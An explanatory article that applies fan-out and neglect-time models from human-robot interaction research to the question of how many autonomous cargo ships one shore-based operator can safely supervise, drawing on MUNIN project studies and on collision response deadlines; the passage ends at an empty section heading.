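# Neglect Tolerance and Fan-Out Models Applied to the Supervision of Autonomous Vessels

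## What it means for one person to supervise several ships

Fan-out is the estimated number of machines that one person can supervise at once. Researchers who worked with ground robots and drones built simple models to calculate it from how long a machine can run before it needs attention and how long that attention takes. The same question now arises in shipping, where several projects have developed cargo ships that navigate themselves for much of a voyage while someone ashore watches over them. A company that gives each ship its own operator has mostly moved a job from sea to land. It can save more by having one person supervise several ships, but doing so also introduces some risks.

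### The remote operation centre and its operators

On a conventional ship, the officer of the watch looks after one vessel and must stay on the bridge unless someone else is there to keep watch. *Autonomous ships and the operator's role in a Shore Control Centre* (Barthelsson and Sagefjord, 2017) cites a Nautical Institute guide for the rule that the bridge must never be left unattended. An autonomous ship may have nobody on its bridge. The people responsible for it work ashore in a remote operation centre, called a shore control centre in older documents, where they monitor one or more ships and control them when necessary. *Alarm and hand-over concepts for human remote operators of autonomous ships* (Porathe, 2023) describes staff who send the ship its voyage plan, follow its progress, change its course or speed if needed, and answer radio calls that the ship relays to them.

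The operator spends most of the watch monitoring. Porathe expects a mature system to run automatically 99 per cent of the time. The ship's software chooses a manoeuvre, informs the operator and carries it out unless the operator intervenes. In Porathe's sketch of the alarm screen, a pie chart counts down the time left before the ship turns, and the operator can let it turn or click on another route. When the software finds no solution, the operator has to advise it or decide for it, perhaps by setting a heading and speed or by dragging a waypoint on the chart. Taking over completely is the last resort, and Porathe doubts that people who have long since lost the skill of handling a ship could manage a fully manual mode.

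How the operator learns of a problem also varies. *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human–Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (Zhang, Xu and Guedes Soares, 2025) distinguishes an operator who evaluates incoming information and decides whether to step in from one who stays on standby until the system requests help. Any estimate of ships per operator has to account for which arrangement applies, because an operator who must spot trouble unaided spends time checking ships that need no attention. Below, a "call" means any event at which a vessel needs the operator's attention, whether the vessel signals it or the operator must notice it.

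### Long transits and short encounters

An ocean voyage consists mostly of transit phases, which are long stretches of open water with few calls for the supervisor's attention. Encounter phases are short periods in dense traffic or confined water, where such calls are frequent. Porathe compares the two phases to work on an ordinary bridge, where one person could easily follow several ships during long watches on an empty sea, but busy waters occupy one officer more or less completely.

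An invented vessel, the reference ship, illustrates the contrast. Its 100-hour voyage consists of 90 hours at sea, with a call to the operator every 15 hours, and 10 hours near the coast, with a call every 30 minutes. These intervals run from the start of one call to the start of the next, and each call takes the operator 10 minutes. The ship makes 6 calls at sea and 20 near the coast, so more than three-quarters of the calls occur in a tenth of the voyage.

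Traffic can lead a ship to call its operator both in mid-ocean and near a coast. In mid-ocean, usually only one other ship is involved. The European research project MUNIN, which ran from 2012 to 2015 and designed an unmanned bulk carrier, simulated such a case. Another vessel failed to give way as the collision regulations required, a red flag appeared on the operator's screen, and the operator had to assess the situation with a supervisor and, if appropriate, steer the ship from shore. The project also examined whether an operator could understand the situation in time when the other ship was four nautical miles away. Two ships meeting head-on, each at 16 knots, the service speed of MUNIN's design, cover that distance in seven and a half minutes, and turning to avoid a collision takes up part of that time. Near a coast, the operator may have several such vessels to consider.

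Machinery faults often develop more slowly, but the ship's location can matter more than what has failed. Porathe describes the case of the *Viking Sky*, a fully crewed cruise ship, off Norway in March 2019. Between five and nine in the morning, its diesel generators registered 18 alarms for low lubricating oil, each of which cleared within seconds. The next alarm came at 13:37, in a storm close to land, and by 13:58 automatic shutdowns had left the ship without propulsion. It drifted to within about a ship's length of grounding before engineers restarted the generators. Porathe relied on an interim accident report and press coverage, so the causes are only probable. An operator ashore would have had hours to act after the morning's alarms, but only 21 minutes after the one at 13:37.

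Weather prompts a call when it exceeds the limits within which the ship's automation can work safely. Braga and Fjørtoft (2025), in *MASS operations in port calls*, give the example of a ship that operates normally while the wind stays below 10 knots, the current below 5 knots and the visibility above 3 nautical miles. Outside those limits the system warns the operator. The values are only examples, and an ocean ship would need much wider limits, since 10 knots is a gentle breeze. If the communication link is lost, the operator cannot answer a call. Porathe concludes that the automation must then handle the situation without help.

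A port approach, by contrast, is a predictable demand on the operator's attention. In MUNIN's scenario, the operator and a shore-based captain arrange a meeting point with a boarding crew and manoeuvre the ship through the channel together. Geography and normal traffic patterns fix much of this in advance, so Porathe suggests that a centre could schedule its operators accordingly, giving more ships to a person on ocean watch and fewer to one handling port entrances.

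Each call has a response deadline, the latest moment at which an intervention can still prevent harm. Braga and Fjørtoft use the term a little more narrowly, for the shortest time between the automation detecting a problem and having to begin a fall-back procedure that puts the ship in a safe state. They compare it with the maximum response time, which runs from the system's request for help until the operator can respond properly. Porathe asks whether this response time is six seconds or six minutes and finds no general answer. An officer who has been following the situation may be ready in seconds, while one who has been busy with another vessel will more likely need minutes.

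### What depends on the number

Kretschmann, Rødseth and colleagues (2015), in *Quantitative assessment*, costed a MUNIN centre for 90 ships with one operator for every six. Its staff would cost about $116,000 per ship a year, against average savings of $945,000 in wages and associated costs for the crew on board. If each operator supervised three ships instead, the centre would need twice as many operators and back-up operators, some 103 more employees. At the centre's average pay, which is higher than an operator's, they would add about $70,000 per ship a year. Over 25 years this comes to at most $1.8 million, before discounting and with pay held constant, out of the $7 million advantage that Kretschmann and colleagues calculated for each autonomous ship. The ratio matters, but on these figures a company could afford to be cautious with it. The supply of officers is another constraint.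 Krogness, in *Autonomous Technology Makes it Possible to be a Mariner*, cites a 2021 industry forecast of a shortage of around 89,000 ships' officers by 2026.

The more ships one person supervises, the more likely it is that two will need attention at once. Krogness reports that developers at Kongsberg Maritime intend to transfer responsibility to another shore crew when that happens. This is sensible, but the number of ships one operator can safely supervise then depends on how many colleagues are free. Supervising few ships is also a problem, because an operator with a single ship in mid-ocean may have nothing to do for a whole watch, and Porathe notes that people are poor at monitoring automation that works well.

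In its closing brochure, *Research in maritime autonomous systems*, the MUNIN project claimed that an unmanned ship could have about a tenth of the collision and foundering risk of a manned one, mainly because there is no crew on board to get tired. Kretschmann and colleagues were more cautious about groundings, which they expected to depend much more on how well the shore centre operates the ship.

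### Where "six ships per operator" comes from

The MUNIN project's own reports support a weaker claim than the six-ship figure that writers on autonomous shipping often attribute to it. Braga and Fjørtoft, for example, write that the project suggested one operator can handle "six ships at the most".

In *Final Report*, MacKinnon, Man and Baldauf (2015) set out to test the hypothesis that one operator could monitor and control six unmanned vessels at the same time, from a workstation that showed the state of each ship with a green, yellow or red flag. Their first two rounds of simulator sessions, in September 2014 and February 2015, examined whether an operator could manage single events on one identified vessel. Only the third round, which the project added in May 2015, tested the harder case, in which participants watched six ships, received multiple alarms from one or two of them, and had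 to deal with distractions such as radio calls.

The participants generally coped, drawing on their experience at sea to decide what to deal with first, though the parallel events demanded more of their attention. MacKinnon and colleagues tested the hypothesis that one operator can manage six ships when two events coincide. They recorded the result as "inconclusive due to limited data analysis" and provisionally kept the hypothesis. They remained confident about the overall concept but warned that more complex events might still overload an operator. The result is weak support for a staffing rule because the study only failed to reject the hypothesis, and did so using a prototype with unfinished software.

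People who repeat MUNIN's figure of six ships per operator tend to leave out its conditions. Porathe, who took part in MUNIN, explains that the project envisaged six ships on the open ocean with very little traffic, fewer in complex areas, and probably one during mooring. MUNIN planned to have a crew on board in congested or restricted waters, so the operator's six ships would all have been on the quiet part of their voyages.

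The operator would have worked with a supervisor who could reassign work, an engineer who handled technical faults, and a captain whose team could steer a ship from a replica bridge. Kretschmann and colleagues budgeted for 12 other people on watch for every 15 operators on shift. Dividing 90 ships among all 27 people gives 3.3 ships per person.

### The basic terms

A person supervising several ships has the same problem as a cook with several pans of risotto. Neglect time is the expected time a machine can run unattended before its performance falls below a chosen threshold. If a pan can stand for eight minutes before the rice begins to stick, its neglect time is eight minutes. Interaction time is the expected time an operator needs to restore acceptable performance, like the two minutes the cook needs to stir the rice back into shape. Together, the two times make up the neglect tolerance.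 They depend on the threshold as well as on the pan, so a cook with stricter standards will have a shorter neglect time on the same stove.

If each pan needs two minutes of stirring and can then be left for eight, the cook can stir four others before returning to the first, so fan-out is five. Utilisation is the share of working time the operator spends attending to vessels. A cook with three pans stirs for six minutes in every ten, a utilisation of 60 per cent. With five pans, utilisation reaches 100 per cent and any delay spoils something. Wait time is how long a vessel that needs attention goes without it. If two pans begin to stick at once, one waits two minutes while the cook stirs the other. It waits longer if the cook is on the telephone and has not noticed.

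### Productive, safe or permitted

A figure such as six ships per operator can mean quite different things, and writers often don't say which they mean.

One measure is how many ships a person can keep productive. *Design for Resilient Human-System Interaction in Autonomy* (Veitch, Kaland and Alsos, 2021) describes a design in which a ship enters a fail-safe state when its software cannot solve a navigation problem, and stays there until someone ashore resolves it. If the ship can hold its position in calm, open water, an operator who responds an hour late delays the ship by an hour. An owner might accept many such delays in exchange for a smaller payroll.

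Safety sets a stricter limit on how many ships one person can supervise. The operator must reach each ship before its response deadline, even when two need help at once, and a good average does not make up for reaching one ship too late. Veitch and colleagues therefore designed their own centre for a single operator and postponed work with several vessels until operation with one had shown an acceptable level of risk.

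A rule or an employer may also limit how many ships one person supervises, and that limit may be well below what a model predicts or, more worryingly, above it. The shore-based operator Massterly had approval for two vessels per operator before it began a trial with three in February 2026, with bridge crews still on board, according to Workboat365's *Massterly Reaches Three-Vessel Remote Supervision Milestone*. The International Maritime Organization adopted a non-mandatory code for autonomous ships that May, according to Kei (2026), in *MASS Momentum*. MUNIN's figure of six ships is partly this kind of number too, because Kretschmann and colleagues used it as a staffing assumption, although MacKinnon and colleagues tested it as a claim about adequate control and workload.

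Fan-out models were first used to study productivity, with robots that suited them. A robot that needs a new command every minute or so gives its operator plenty of practice and the researcher plenty of intervals to average, and if the operator is late, the robot usually stands idle. The reference ship in transit needs ten minutes of attention every fifteen hours. When it does, its operator may have had nothing to do since the start of the watch or may be handling another ship's emergency, and a late response could lead to a collision. Can models built for robots that need frequent commands be used for ships that seldom need attention but need it urgently when they do?

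## Calculating fan-out from neglect time and interaction time

Computer scientists at Brigham Young University published two formulas for fan-out in the early 2000s. Both compare how long a robot can work between interventions with how long each intervention takes. They differ in how they treat the time when a robot is working while its operator attends to it. This difference hardly matters for a ship in mid-ocean, but it can matter near a coast.

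### Two formulas and how they fit together

Olsen and Goodrich (2003), in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, started from the share of an operator's time that one robot takes up. Suppose the operator attends to a robot for an interaction time IT and then leaves it alone for a neglect time NT. Each cycle lasts IT + NT, so the robot takes up IT/(IT + NT) of the operator's time. Olsen and Goodrich called this fraction the robot attention demand. If one robot takes up a fifth of the operator's time, five robots take up all of it, so fan-out (FO) is one divided by the attention demand:

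FO = (IT + NT)/IT = NT/IT + 1

In *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005) explained the same formula by counting. While one robot runs unattended, the operator has time for NT/IT interactions with other robots, and the "+ 1" is the unattended robot.

Olsen and Wood (2004), in *Fan-out*, used activity time (AT) instead of neglect time. Activity time is how long a robot makes useful progress after a command, whether or not the operator is watching it:

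FO = AT/IT

Activity time replaced neglect time in the fan-out formula because neglect time had proved hard to measure. Neglect time was first measured by putting a simulated robot in a random place, giving it a random goal and timing how long it ran before arriving or getting stuck. The results were consistently too long, because in practice people redirected a robot early when they saw it heading for a dead end, or gave it a nearer goal when they did not trust it with a distant one. Activity time was easier to record, since it ran from one command until the robot stopped making progress or received another.

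A further equation links the two times. If O is the share of the interaction time in which the robot is also active, then

AT = O × IT + NT

Dividing by IT gives AT/IT = O + NT/IT. When O is 1, the two formulas agree. Olsen and Wood's example is a car, which moves almost the whole time the driver is steering it. Its neglect time is close to zero, so its fan-out is about one. When O is 0, Olsen and Wood's formula gives a result exactly one lower than the other formula. Their example is a factory robot that does nothing during a day of set-up and then runs for days or months.

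Both answers are right, because they count different things. Suppose a machine, like the cook's pans, needs two minutes of attention and then runs alone for eight, but stands still during the two minutes. NT/IT + 1 again gives five, which includes the one machine that is standing still at any moment, while AT/IT gives four, the number working.

A ship under way normally keeps moving while its operator deals with a call, so O is close to 1 and either formula works. The exception is a ship that stops to wait for help, as in Veitch and colleagues' design.

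### Fan-out for the reference ship

At sea, the reference ship calls its operator every 900 minutes and each call takes 10 minutes, so the neglect time is 890 minutes and fan-out is 890/10 + 1, or 90 ships. Near the coast, it calls every 30 minutes, so the neglect time is 20 minutes and fan-out is 20/10 + 1, or 3 ships. Over the whole voyage, 26 calls take up 260 of 6,000 minutes, which gives an average fan-out of 6,000/260, or about 23 ships. This average is too low for the open sea and too high for the coast.

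Someone working from a log of calls might mistake the 30 minutes between the start of one call and the start of the next for the neglect time. The formula would then give four ships near the coast, although four 10-minute calls do not fit into half an hour. At sea, the same mistake would be hard to notice because it gives 91 ships instead of 90.

Multiplying the number of ships by the attention demand of each gives the operator's utilisation. If the six ships that MUNIN envisaged behaved like the reference ship at sea, they would keep their operator busy for 6.7 per cent of the time. Six such ships near the coast would require 200 per cent utilisation, equivalent to two operators working without a break.

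### Testing the formula with races through a maze

Olsen and Wood tested their formula with simulated robots that searched a maze for targets. There were three types of robot, and the user steered them all the same way, by dragging a small square to where the robot should go. A "simple" robot headed straight for the square and stopped at the first obstacle. A "bounce" robot bounced off obstacles and kept trying to get closer, but it got trapped in dead ends. A "plan" robot detected the obstacles within a certain radius and worked out the shortest way around them.

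The first participants were paid students who worked alone, and some of them just waited out the session to collect their pay. Olsen and Wood then organised races, with eight people in a room at identical workstations and prizes for the first three. Fan-out was much higher and more uniform in the races. In the first competition, each person ran eight races with 18 robots, 10 targets and obstacles covering 35 per cent of the maze. The second competition was identical except that obstacles covered 22 per cent.

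Olsen and Wood measured fan-out by providing eighteen robots, more than anyone could use, then counting how many were active at regular intervals and averaging the counts. The alternative, adding robots one at a time until the team stopped improving, would have taken many more runs.

| Obstacles | Robot | Fan-out | Activity time | Interaction effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | Simple | 1.46 | 4.36 | 3.06 |
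| 35% | Bounce | 2.94 | 7.82 | 2.77 |
| 35% | Plan | 5.11 | 14.42 | 2.88 |
| 22% | Simple | 1.84 | 4.99 | 2.88 |
| 22% | Bounce | 3.36 | 11.36 | 3.38 |
| 22% | Plan | 9.09 | 24.18 | 2.69 |

Olsen and Wood printed the activity times without a unit. They could not time the interactions directly, because most of an interaction takes place in the user's head. Instead, they rearranged the formula to divide activity time by fan-out and called the result interaction effort. All three robots had the same controls, so their interaction effort should have been the same if the formula was correct. In each competition it was nearly constant, with no statistically significant difference between robots, even though fan-out with 22 per cent obstacles was about five times as high for the plan robot as for the simple one.

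This test is weaker than it seems. If five robots are active on average and each command keeps a robot active for 15 seconds, the user must be giving a command every three seconds. Dividing activity time by fan-out gives the average time between commands. In the races, people with more robots than they could use gave commands at much the same pace whichever type of robot they had. The time between commands equals the interaction time only if the user is always busy. An operator with six reference ships at sea receives a call every two and a half hours, so Olsen and Wood's method would give two and a half hours as the interaction time for a ten-minute call. Finding the interaction time for ships requires timing the calls directly.

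### Where the formula began to fail

In a third competition, Olsen and Wood repeated the first on a smaller display, so users had to scroll around the maze. Interaction effort rose by 25 per cent for the bounce robot, 26 per cent for the plan robot and 46 per cent for the simple one. A worse interface should make interaction harder, so the increase supports the measure. But the three robots still shared controls, and the simple robot now differed significantly from the other two in interaction effort.

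Olsen and Wood explained that the simple robot's fan-out had fallen to 1.12. Its users were almost fully occupied with one robot and gave it one command after another with very little planning. They spent more of their time planning with the other robots.

A fourth competition varied the robots' speed. Slower robots had higher fan-out because they take longer to reach an obstacle, so users can leave them alone for longer. The bounce robot's fan-out was 4.44 at the lowest speed and 1.62 at five times that speed. The fastest simple robots had a fan-out of 0.89, which means users could not keep even one of them moving all the time, and interaction effort again departed from its usual level.

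A higher fan-out did not mean more work got done. The number of active bounce robots multiplied by their speed, a rough measure of the ground they covered, was about 13 at the lowest speed and 24 at the highest. Olsen and Goodrich had warned that slowing a robot down lengthens its neglect time but also its journey. If a shipping company halved the speed of its ships, each ship might need attention half as often and an operator could supervise twice as many, but the company would need roughly twice as many ships to carry the same cargo.

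Fan-out in the four competitions ranged from 0.89 to 9.09. The formula was least reliable near the bottom of that range, where the fan-out for a ship entering port would fall. The reference ship's fan-out of 90 at sea is about ten times the highest value. Whetten, Goodrich and Guo report in *Beyond Robot Fan-Out* that fan-out in practice goes up to about 12 to 16 robots for one operator. The figure of 90 is therefore an extrapolation that no experiment with robots supports.

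### When the task sets the limit

The task can also lower the measured fan-out, an effect Olsen and Wood called task saturation. When all their robots started in one corner of the maze, there was too little room to get many of them moving, so Olsen and Wood spread the starting positions around the edge. They also hid the parts of the maze that no robot had visited, because there was too little work for so many robots when users could see the whole maze from the start. Even then, the number of active robots fell towards the end of a run, as fewer targets remained.

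Cargo ships do not run out of work in this way, since each has its own voyage, but a trial at sea can still produce a fan-out estimate that depends on the trial's design. In *Identifying Predictive Metrics for Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots*, Crandall and Cummings (2007) asked 12 people to use two, four, six or eight robots to collect objects from a simulated maze. Teams did best with between four and six robots. When Crandall and Cummings estimated fan-out from the average number of active robots, the estimate grew with the number of robots supplied.

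NT/IT + 1 had the same fault. Operators with few robots had spare time and kept changing the robots' routes, which shortened the neglect times. Only the sessions with six or eight robots produced estimates in the right range. A trial with one ship per operator could therefore understate how long a ship can be left alone, because the operator has nothing else to do.

### Why interaction time should grow with the number of ships

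Olsen and Wood proposed that interaction time has at least four parts:

1. monitoring all the robots and selecting the one that needs attention next
2. switching context, which means recalling or working out what that robot was doing and what has gone wrong
3. solving the problem
4. entering the command

Olsen and Goodrich expected the first two parts of interaction time to take longer as the number of robots increases, because there are more robots to check and their situations vary more. They estimated that the time needed to find a robot that needs help grows at a rate between the logarithm of the number of robots and the number itself.

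An alarm that identifies the robot most in need of attention removes most of the searching. But the operator must still understand the situation, which may take longer if the operator does not know why the software chose that robot. Olsen and Goodrich thought that the need to understand each new situation was probably the largest limit on fan-out, however capable the robots became.

The evidence that interaction time grows with team size is mixed. In Olsen and Wood's speed test, interaction effort for the bounce robot rose from 2.53 to 3.51 as fan-out rose from 1.62 to 4.44, as they would expect if monitoring and switching took longer. Crandall and Cummings found that interactions were slightly shorter in larger teams, by 2.34 seconds with eight robots compared with two. However, their definition of interaction time excludes the time spent choosing a robot, and their display showed a warning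 beside any robot that needed input. They also estimated that people chose the right robot less often when there were more robots.

When fan-out is high, it drops sharply if interaction time grows even slightly with each added ship. Suppose a call from the reference ship takes 10 minutes plus six seconds for every other ship in the operator's care. The six seconds are invented, but they do not seem excessive for checking on another ship. With 57 ships at sea, each call takes 15.6 minutes and the operator has no time for another ship, so fan-out falls from 90 to 57. Near the coast, three ships would need 30.6 minutes of attention in every 30, so fan-out falls from three to two.

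### When the ships are in different phases

The two formulas apply to identical machines, but an operator may have one ship near a coast and several in mid-ocean. For mixed teams, Crandall and colleagues proposed a feasibility rule. An operator can manage a team only if each machine's neglect time is long enough to cover the interaction times of all the others:

NT of each machine ≥ sum of the ITs of all the other machines

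If the machines are identical, this gives the same limit as NT/IT + 1. If they differ, the machine with the shortest neglect time usually sets the limit. A reference ship near the coast has a neglect time of 20 minutes, which covers two 10-minute calls. Its operator can take on at most two more ships, even if both are in mid-ocean and rarely call, although the three ships together would keep the operator busy only 36 per cent of the time.

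*Towards Predicting Robot Team Performance* (Crandall, Nielsen and Goodrich, 2003) had used a looser condition, that the robots' attention demands add up to no more than 1. The coastal ship takes up a third of the operator's time and each ship at sea takes up a ninetieth, so the operator could also supervise 60 ships at sea. That makes 61 ships in total, compared with 3 under the stricter rule.

The stricter rule suits an operator who attends to every machine once in each round. Ships at sea do not need attention that often, so the rule overstates the work they create. The looser rule is correct about the total work but ignores its timing. Sixty ships at sea produce an average of four calls an hour, and three calls within 20 minutes would not be unusual. Either the coastal ship or one of the others would then have to wait. The stricter rule is the safer starting point for a company choosing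 a number, although it may cost more in wages than necessary.

Longer tasks make the timing harder still. If bringing a ship into port takes an hour of continuous attention, the operator cannot also be responsible for a reference ship near the coast, which can be left for only 20 minutes.

### Why the results are upper bounds

Crandall and colleagues described fan-out as an upper bound for identical robots that perform independently of one another. The independence condition does not hold when two ships under the same operator meet in a channel.

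Reaching the bound also requires perfect timing. With three reference ships near the coast, the first must call on the hour, the second at ten past, the third at twenty past, and the first again at half past. Utilisation is 100 per cent, so the operator cannot take a break, and if one call lasts 12 minutes, every later call starts late.

In practice, two ships can call at once, and one then has to wait ten minutes. In that time, two ships meeting head-on from four nautical miles apart could collide. Calls could coincide even for an operator with just two ships in mid-ocean, whose utilisation is 2.2 per cent and whose theoretical fan-out is 90. Later versions of the formula include wait time, which lowers the calculated fan-out.

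*Reverse to Advance* (2026) uses the same arithmetic to estimate how busy one person would be if ten robots practised a task at the same time. In a trial with one robot and a test tube, the person intervened for 42 of the 1,365 seconds the robot ran, so ten robots would take up 30.8 per cent of the person's time. The paper adds that such averages do not set an upper limit on simultaneous alerts or waiting times.

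Assigning an operator as many robots as the fan-out formula allows may be a poor choice even when nothing goes wrong. Whetten and colleagues note that the formula assumes an ideal operator who returns to each robot exactly when its performance falls to the lower threshold and leaves exactly when it reaches the upper one. In their simulation, where the theoretical fan-out was ten, the team performed best when the operator used only about half of that capacity and spent some of the free time attending to robots early. Two operators with five robots each outperformed one operator with ten, even after a 20 per cent deduction for communication.

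The figure of one half depends on how Whetten and colleagues designed their simulation, in which a robot's performance declined steadily from the moment the operator left it. The performance of a ship holding its course on an empty ocean does not decline in this way, and the ship gains little from early attention. Near a coast, however, an operator with time to spare can study the traffic ahead and change a ship's course before it needs to request help.

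## Deciding how long a ship may be left alone

The neglect time in a fan-out calculation is partly the analyst's choice, because it depends on how much decline in performance they will accept. With robots, that choice mostly affects how much work gets done. A ship may show no decline until it is too late to prevent a collision, so the analyst needs to know how long a ship's call for an operator's help can wait, as well as how often such calls come.

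### How a threshold determines both times

Crandall and colleagues derived neglect time and interaction time from two curves. One shows how a robot's performance falls while the operator is busy elsewhere, and the other how it recovers when the operator returns. For a robot in a maze, performance was its progress towards the goal divided by the greatest progress possible. A robot with a top speed of 30 inches per second that got 12 inches closer in one second scored 40 per cent. A robot that moved away from its goal scored negatively.

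The analyst then sets a minimum acceptable level of performance. The operator has to return slightly before performance drops to that level, because it can keep falling while the operator works out what the robot is doing.

Suppose a robot performs at 80 per cent when the operator leaves it and then loses one percentage point per second. On returning, the operator needs five seconds to understand the situation, while performance keeps falling, and then restores four points per second. With a threshold of 60 per cent, the operator can stay away for 15 seconds and needs 10 seconds to bring the robot back to 80 per cent. Fan-out is 2.5, or two robots in practice. With the same robot and controls but a threshold of 40 per cent, the operator can stay away for 35 seconds and needs 15 seconds for the recovery. Fan-out rises to 3.3, or three robots, but each robot's average performance drops from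 70 to 60 per cent.

In their studies, Crandall and colleagues chose thresholds based on average performance. They suggested that an analyst could instead require, for example, 90 per cent confidence that the robot will not fail. This standard is closer to what a ship needs.

### Testing the method on robots

To plot the curves, Crandall and colleagues needed people to neglect a robot for a known length of time, so they locked participants out of its controls and gave them another task. This stopped people with time to spare from returning early. It also took their attention off the robot, so the recovery curve included the effort of reorienting to it.

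In the first study, 40 students with no experience of the robots drove them through simulated mazes. Between interactions they did two-digit sums or drove a second robot. They steered by joystick, by telling the robot what to do at the next junction, or by laying out a series of waypoints. In a maze of moderate complexity, a robot following waypoints still performed at about 40 per cent of its capacity after 30 seconds without attention, while performance under the other two methods had fallen to zero or near zero.

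Eight students then drove a real robot through a condemned building and played Tetris when they were not attending to it. Waypoints had been the better method overall in the simulator, but the real robot could not determine its position precisely and sometimes misplaced them. With junction commands, it performed better than with waypoints while a student was attending to it, but its performance fell faster when it was neglected. Curves measured in a simulator may therefore be wrong for the real machine, which matters for ships because most trials with several vessels take place in simulators.

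The third study tested whether curves measured on individual robots could predict the performance of a team. Thirteen people supplied the curves for two control methods, junction commands and a more automated method in which the robot explored a region and planned its own route. Crandall and colleagues used the curves to predict how long one person with three robots would take to collect nine targets, for each mix of the two methods at three levels of maze complexity. Another 24 people then ran the teams.

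The predictions were close in the simplest mazes, although the data did not reach statistical significance. In more complex mazes, teams with two or three junction-command robots finished much sooner than predicted. Their operators had too much to do, so they stationed the robots in different parts of the maze, waited for a target to appear near one of them and ignored the rest. This worked because any robot could collect any target, whereas the model assumed that each robot had its own job.

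Even so, the model ranked the teams almost correctly, which may be enough for a designer choosing between two control systems. A shipping company, however, needs an accurate number. Its operators also cannot cope with overload by ignoring a ship, because no other ship can finish that ship's voyage.

### When performance stays level until it is too late

If performance means progress along the route, a ship on a steady course scores close to 100 per cent for days, even in the last minutes before a collision, so no threshold on that scale gives a useful warning.

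Ships also provide far less data. The 40 students in the first study took part in 120 ten-minute sessions, and those 20 hours were enough to plot the curves for three steering methods. The reference ship calls its operator once or twice in 20 hours at sea.

A threshold based on confidence avoids the first problem. Suppose the reference ship's calls at sea come at random, 15 hours apart on average. The probability of no call in *t* hours is then e^(−t/15). An operator who wants 90 per cent confidence that the ship will not need help can leave it for about 95 minutes. For 99 per cent confidence, the limit is 9 minutes. If each call takes 10 minutes, fan-out falls from 90 ships to 10 at 90 per cent confidence, and to 1 at 99 per cent.

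These lower figures are too pessimistic for a ship that can ask for help, because they treat every call as a failure. A call does no harm if the operator answers in time. The trouble is that neglect time merges two quantities:

- the interval between calls, which determines how much work the ship creates
- the time a call can wait, which determines how soon the operator must be free

Treating the time between calls for help and the time a call can wait for an answer as one quantity matters little for a robot in a maze, since a stuck robot starts losing output at once and loses more the longer it waits. For a ship, the two times can differ by a factor of a hundred. The reference ship calls every 15 hours at sea, but some of those calls may need an answer within minutes. Another ship that calls just as often but can always wait several hours for an answer has the same fan-out.

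### How long a call can wait

Suppose two ships meet head-on at 15 knots each. The distance between them shrinks at 30 knots, or half a nautical mile per minute. If the autonomous ship detects the other at 6 miles and must begin to avoid it by 2 miles, 4 miles remain, which takes 8 minutes. In general:

minutes available = 60 × (detection range − action range) / closing speed

With ranges in nautical miles, speeds in knots and the action range fixed at 2 miles, this gives:

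| Detection range | 10 knots each | 15 knots each | 20 knots each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 miles | 6 minutes | 4 minutes | 3 minutes |
| 6 miles | 12 minutes | 8 minutes | 6 minutes |
| 12 miles | 30 minutes | 20 minutes | 15 minutes |

Halving the detection range more than halves the time for deciding what to do, because the last two miles are never available for that. If two ships approach head-on at 15 knots each, reducing the range from 6 miles to 3 cuts the time from 8 minutes to 2.

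The figures for 20 knots slightly overstate the time available, since faster ships need to act farther apart. At 15 knots each, the 2-mile limit leaves four minutes before the ships would meet. If ships at 20 knots also need four minutes, they have to act by 2.7 miles, and the operator has 5 minutes instead of 6. Direction matters even more, since a ship at 15 knots catching up with another at 10 knots on the same course takes 48 minutes to close from 6 miles to 2.

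The operator gets the full 8 minutes only if the ship alerts them as soon as it detects the other vessel. If the software first tries to find its own solution and alerts the operator at 4 miles, only 4 minutes remain.

A fault can also shorten the time available without affecting the ship's progress. Park and Kim (2025), in *STPA analysis for safe operation of maritime autonomous surface ship*, look for hidden hazards of this kind in ships that have lost some capability but are still within their operating limits. If a radar fault cuts detection range from 12 miles to 4, the time available in the head-on case falls from 20 minutes to 4. On an empty sea, an operator who relies on the old figure will notice the change only when another ship appears, unless the fault itself prompts a call.

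### Comparing the deadline with the operator's response

Rødseth, Wennersberg and Nordahl (2021), in *Towards approval of autonomous ship systems by their operational envelope*, offer a way to decide when an operator can turn to something else. A ship's operational envelope describes the conditions the ship can handle, such as traffic, wind and the state of its engine, and whether software or a person is responsible for each function in those conditions. For conditions within the envelope, they compare the response deadline with the operator's maximum response time, as Braga and Fjørtoft do. Their deadline is the shortest time for which the automation can keep the ship safe without help. The operator can safely leave the ship alone only if the deadline is longer than the response time.

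Rødseth and colleagues give rough response times of 20 minutes for a sleeping crew and one minute for someone awake but doing another task. Rødseth and Wennersberg (2023), in *A Criticism of Proposed Levels of Autonomy for MASS*, think an operator ashore would very likely need less than a minute. This opinion rests partly on experiments with car drivers and assumes a control room like MUNIN's, with colleagues to take on the harder cases. If it is right, the 8 minutes in the head-on example are plenty for an operator at the desk. If the only qualified person is asleep on board, the ship would have to detect the other vessel more than 12 miles away.

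Each function on a ship has its own deadline, and the shortest one applies to the whole ship. If a cooling fault can wait two hours but the ship may meet another vessel with 8 minutes' notice, the operator can leave the ship alone for at most 8 minutes.

The software must also be able to predict the deadline. Rødseth and Wennersberg give the example of an ordinary autopilot. When there is nothing ahead for a known time, the officer can trust it to steer alone. Among obstacles, the officer has to watch continuously, even though the autopilot is doing the same job. If an anti-collision radar can sound an alarm early enough, the officer can look away until it does. A ship can therefore steer itself in some conditions where its operator cannot look away.

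Rødseth and colleagues' comparison becomes much harder to satisfy when one person supervises several ships, because the response time then includes any work on another ship that the operator cannot interrupt. If the operator has just begun a 10-minute call and needs another minute to get ready for the next, the second ship may wait 11 minutes. That is too long for the head-on case, in which the ship would have to detect the other vessel at more than 7.5 miles. With three ships, two calls could come first, increasing the wait to 21 minutes and the required range to 12.5 miles.

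Such coincidences may be rare, and an operator who can break off a routine call or pass it to a colleague avoids most of them. But a company that assigns ships based on a one-minute response assumes its operators can always do this.

The International Maritime Organization's (IMO) code for autonomous ships also uses the operational envelope. Under the code, which appears in IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on its 111th Session* (2026), operators should have "ample time" to understand the situation and take control, but the code sets no number of minutes. It does allow for the time needed to change with the number of ships. If a centre has approval for operators to control one ship, adding a second may require reviewing the assumptions behind that approval.

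The comparison also assumes that the software can detect its own problems. A ship acting on faulty data may turn towards danger without alerting anyone. The University of York's *Boundaries Of AUTonomy (BOAUT)* project studied how operators ashore could detect and diagnose such deviations in time. For problems that only a person would notice, the operator has to check the ship at intervals shorter than the deadline, however rarely it sends an alert.

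### When stopping is not safe

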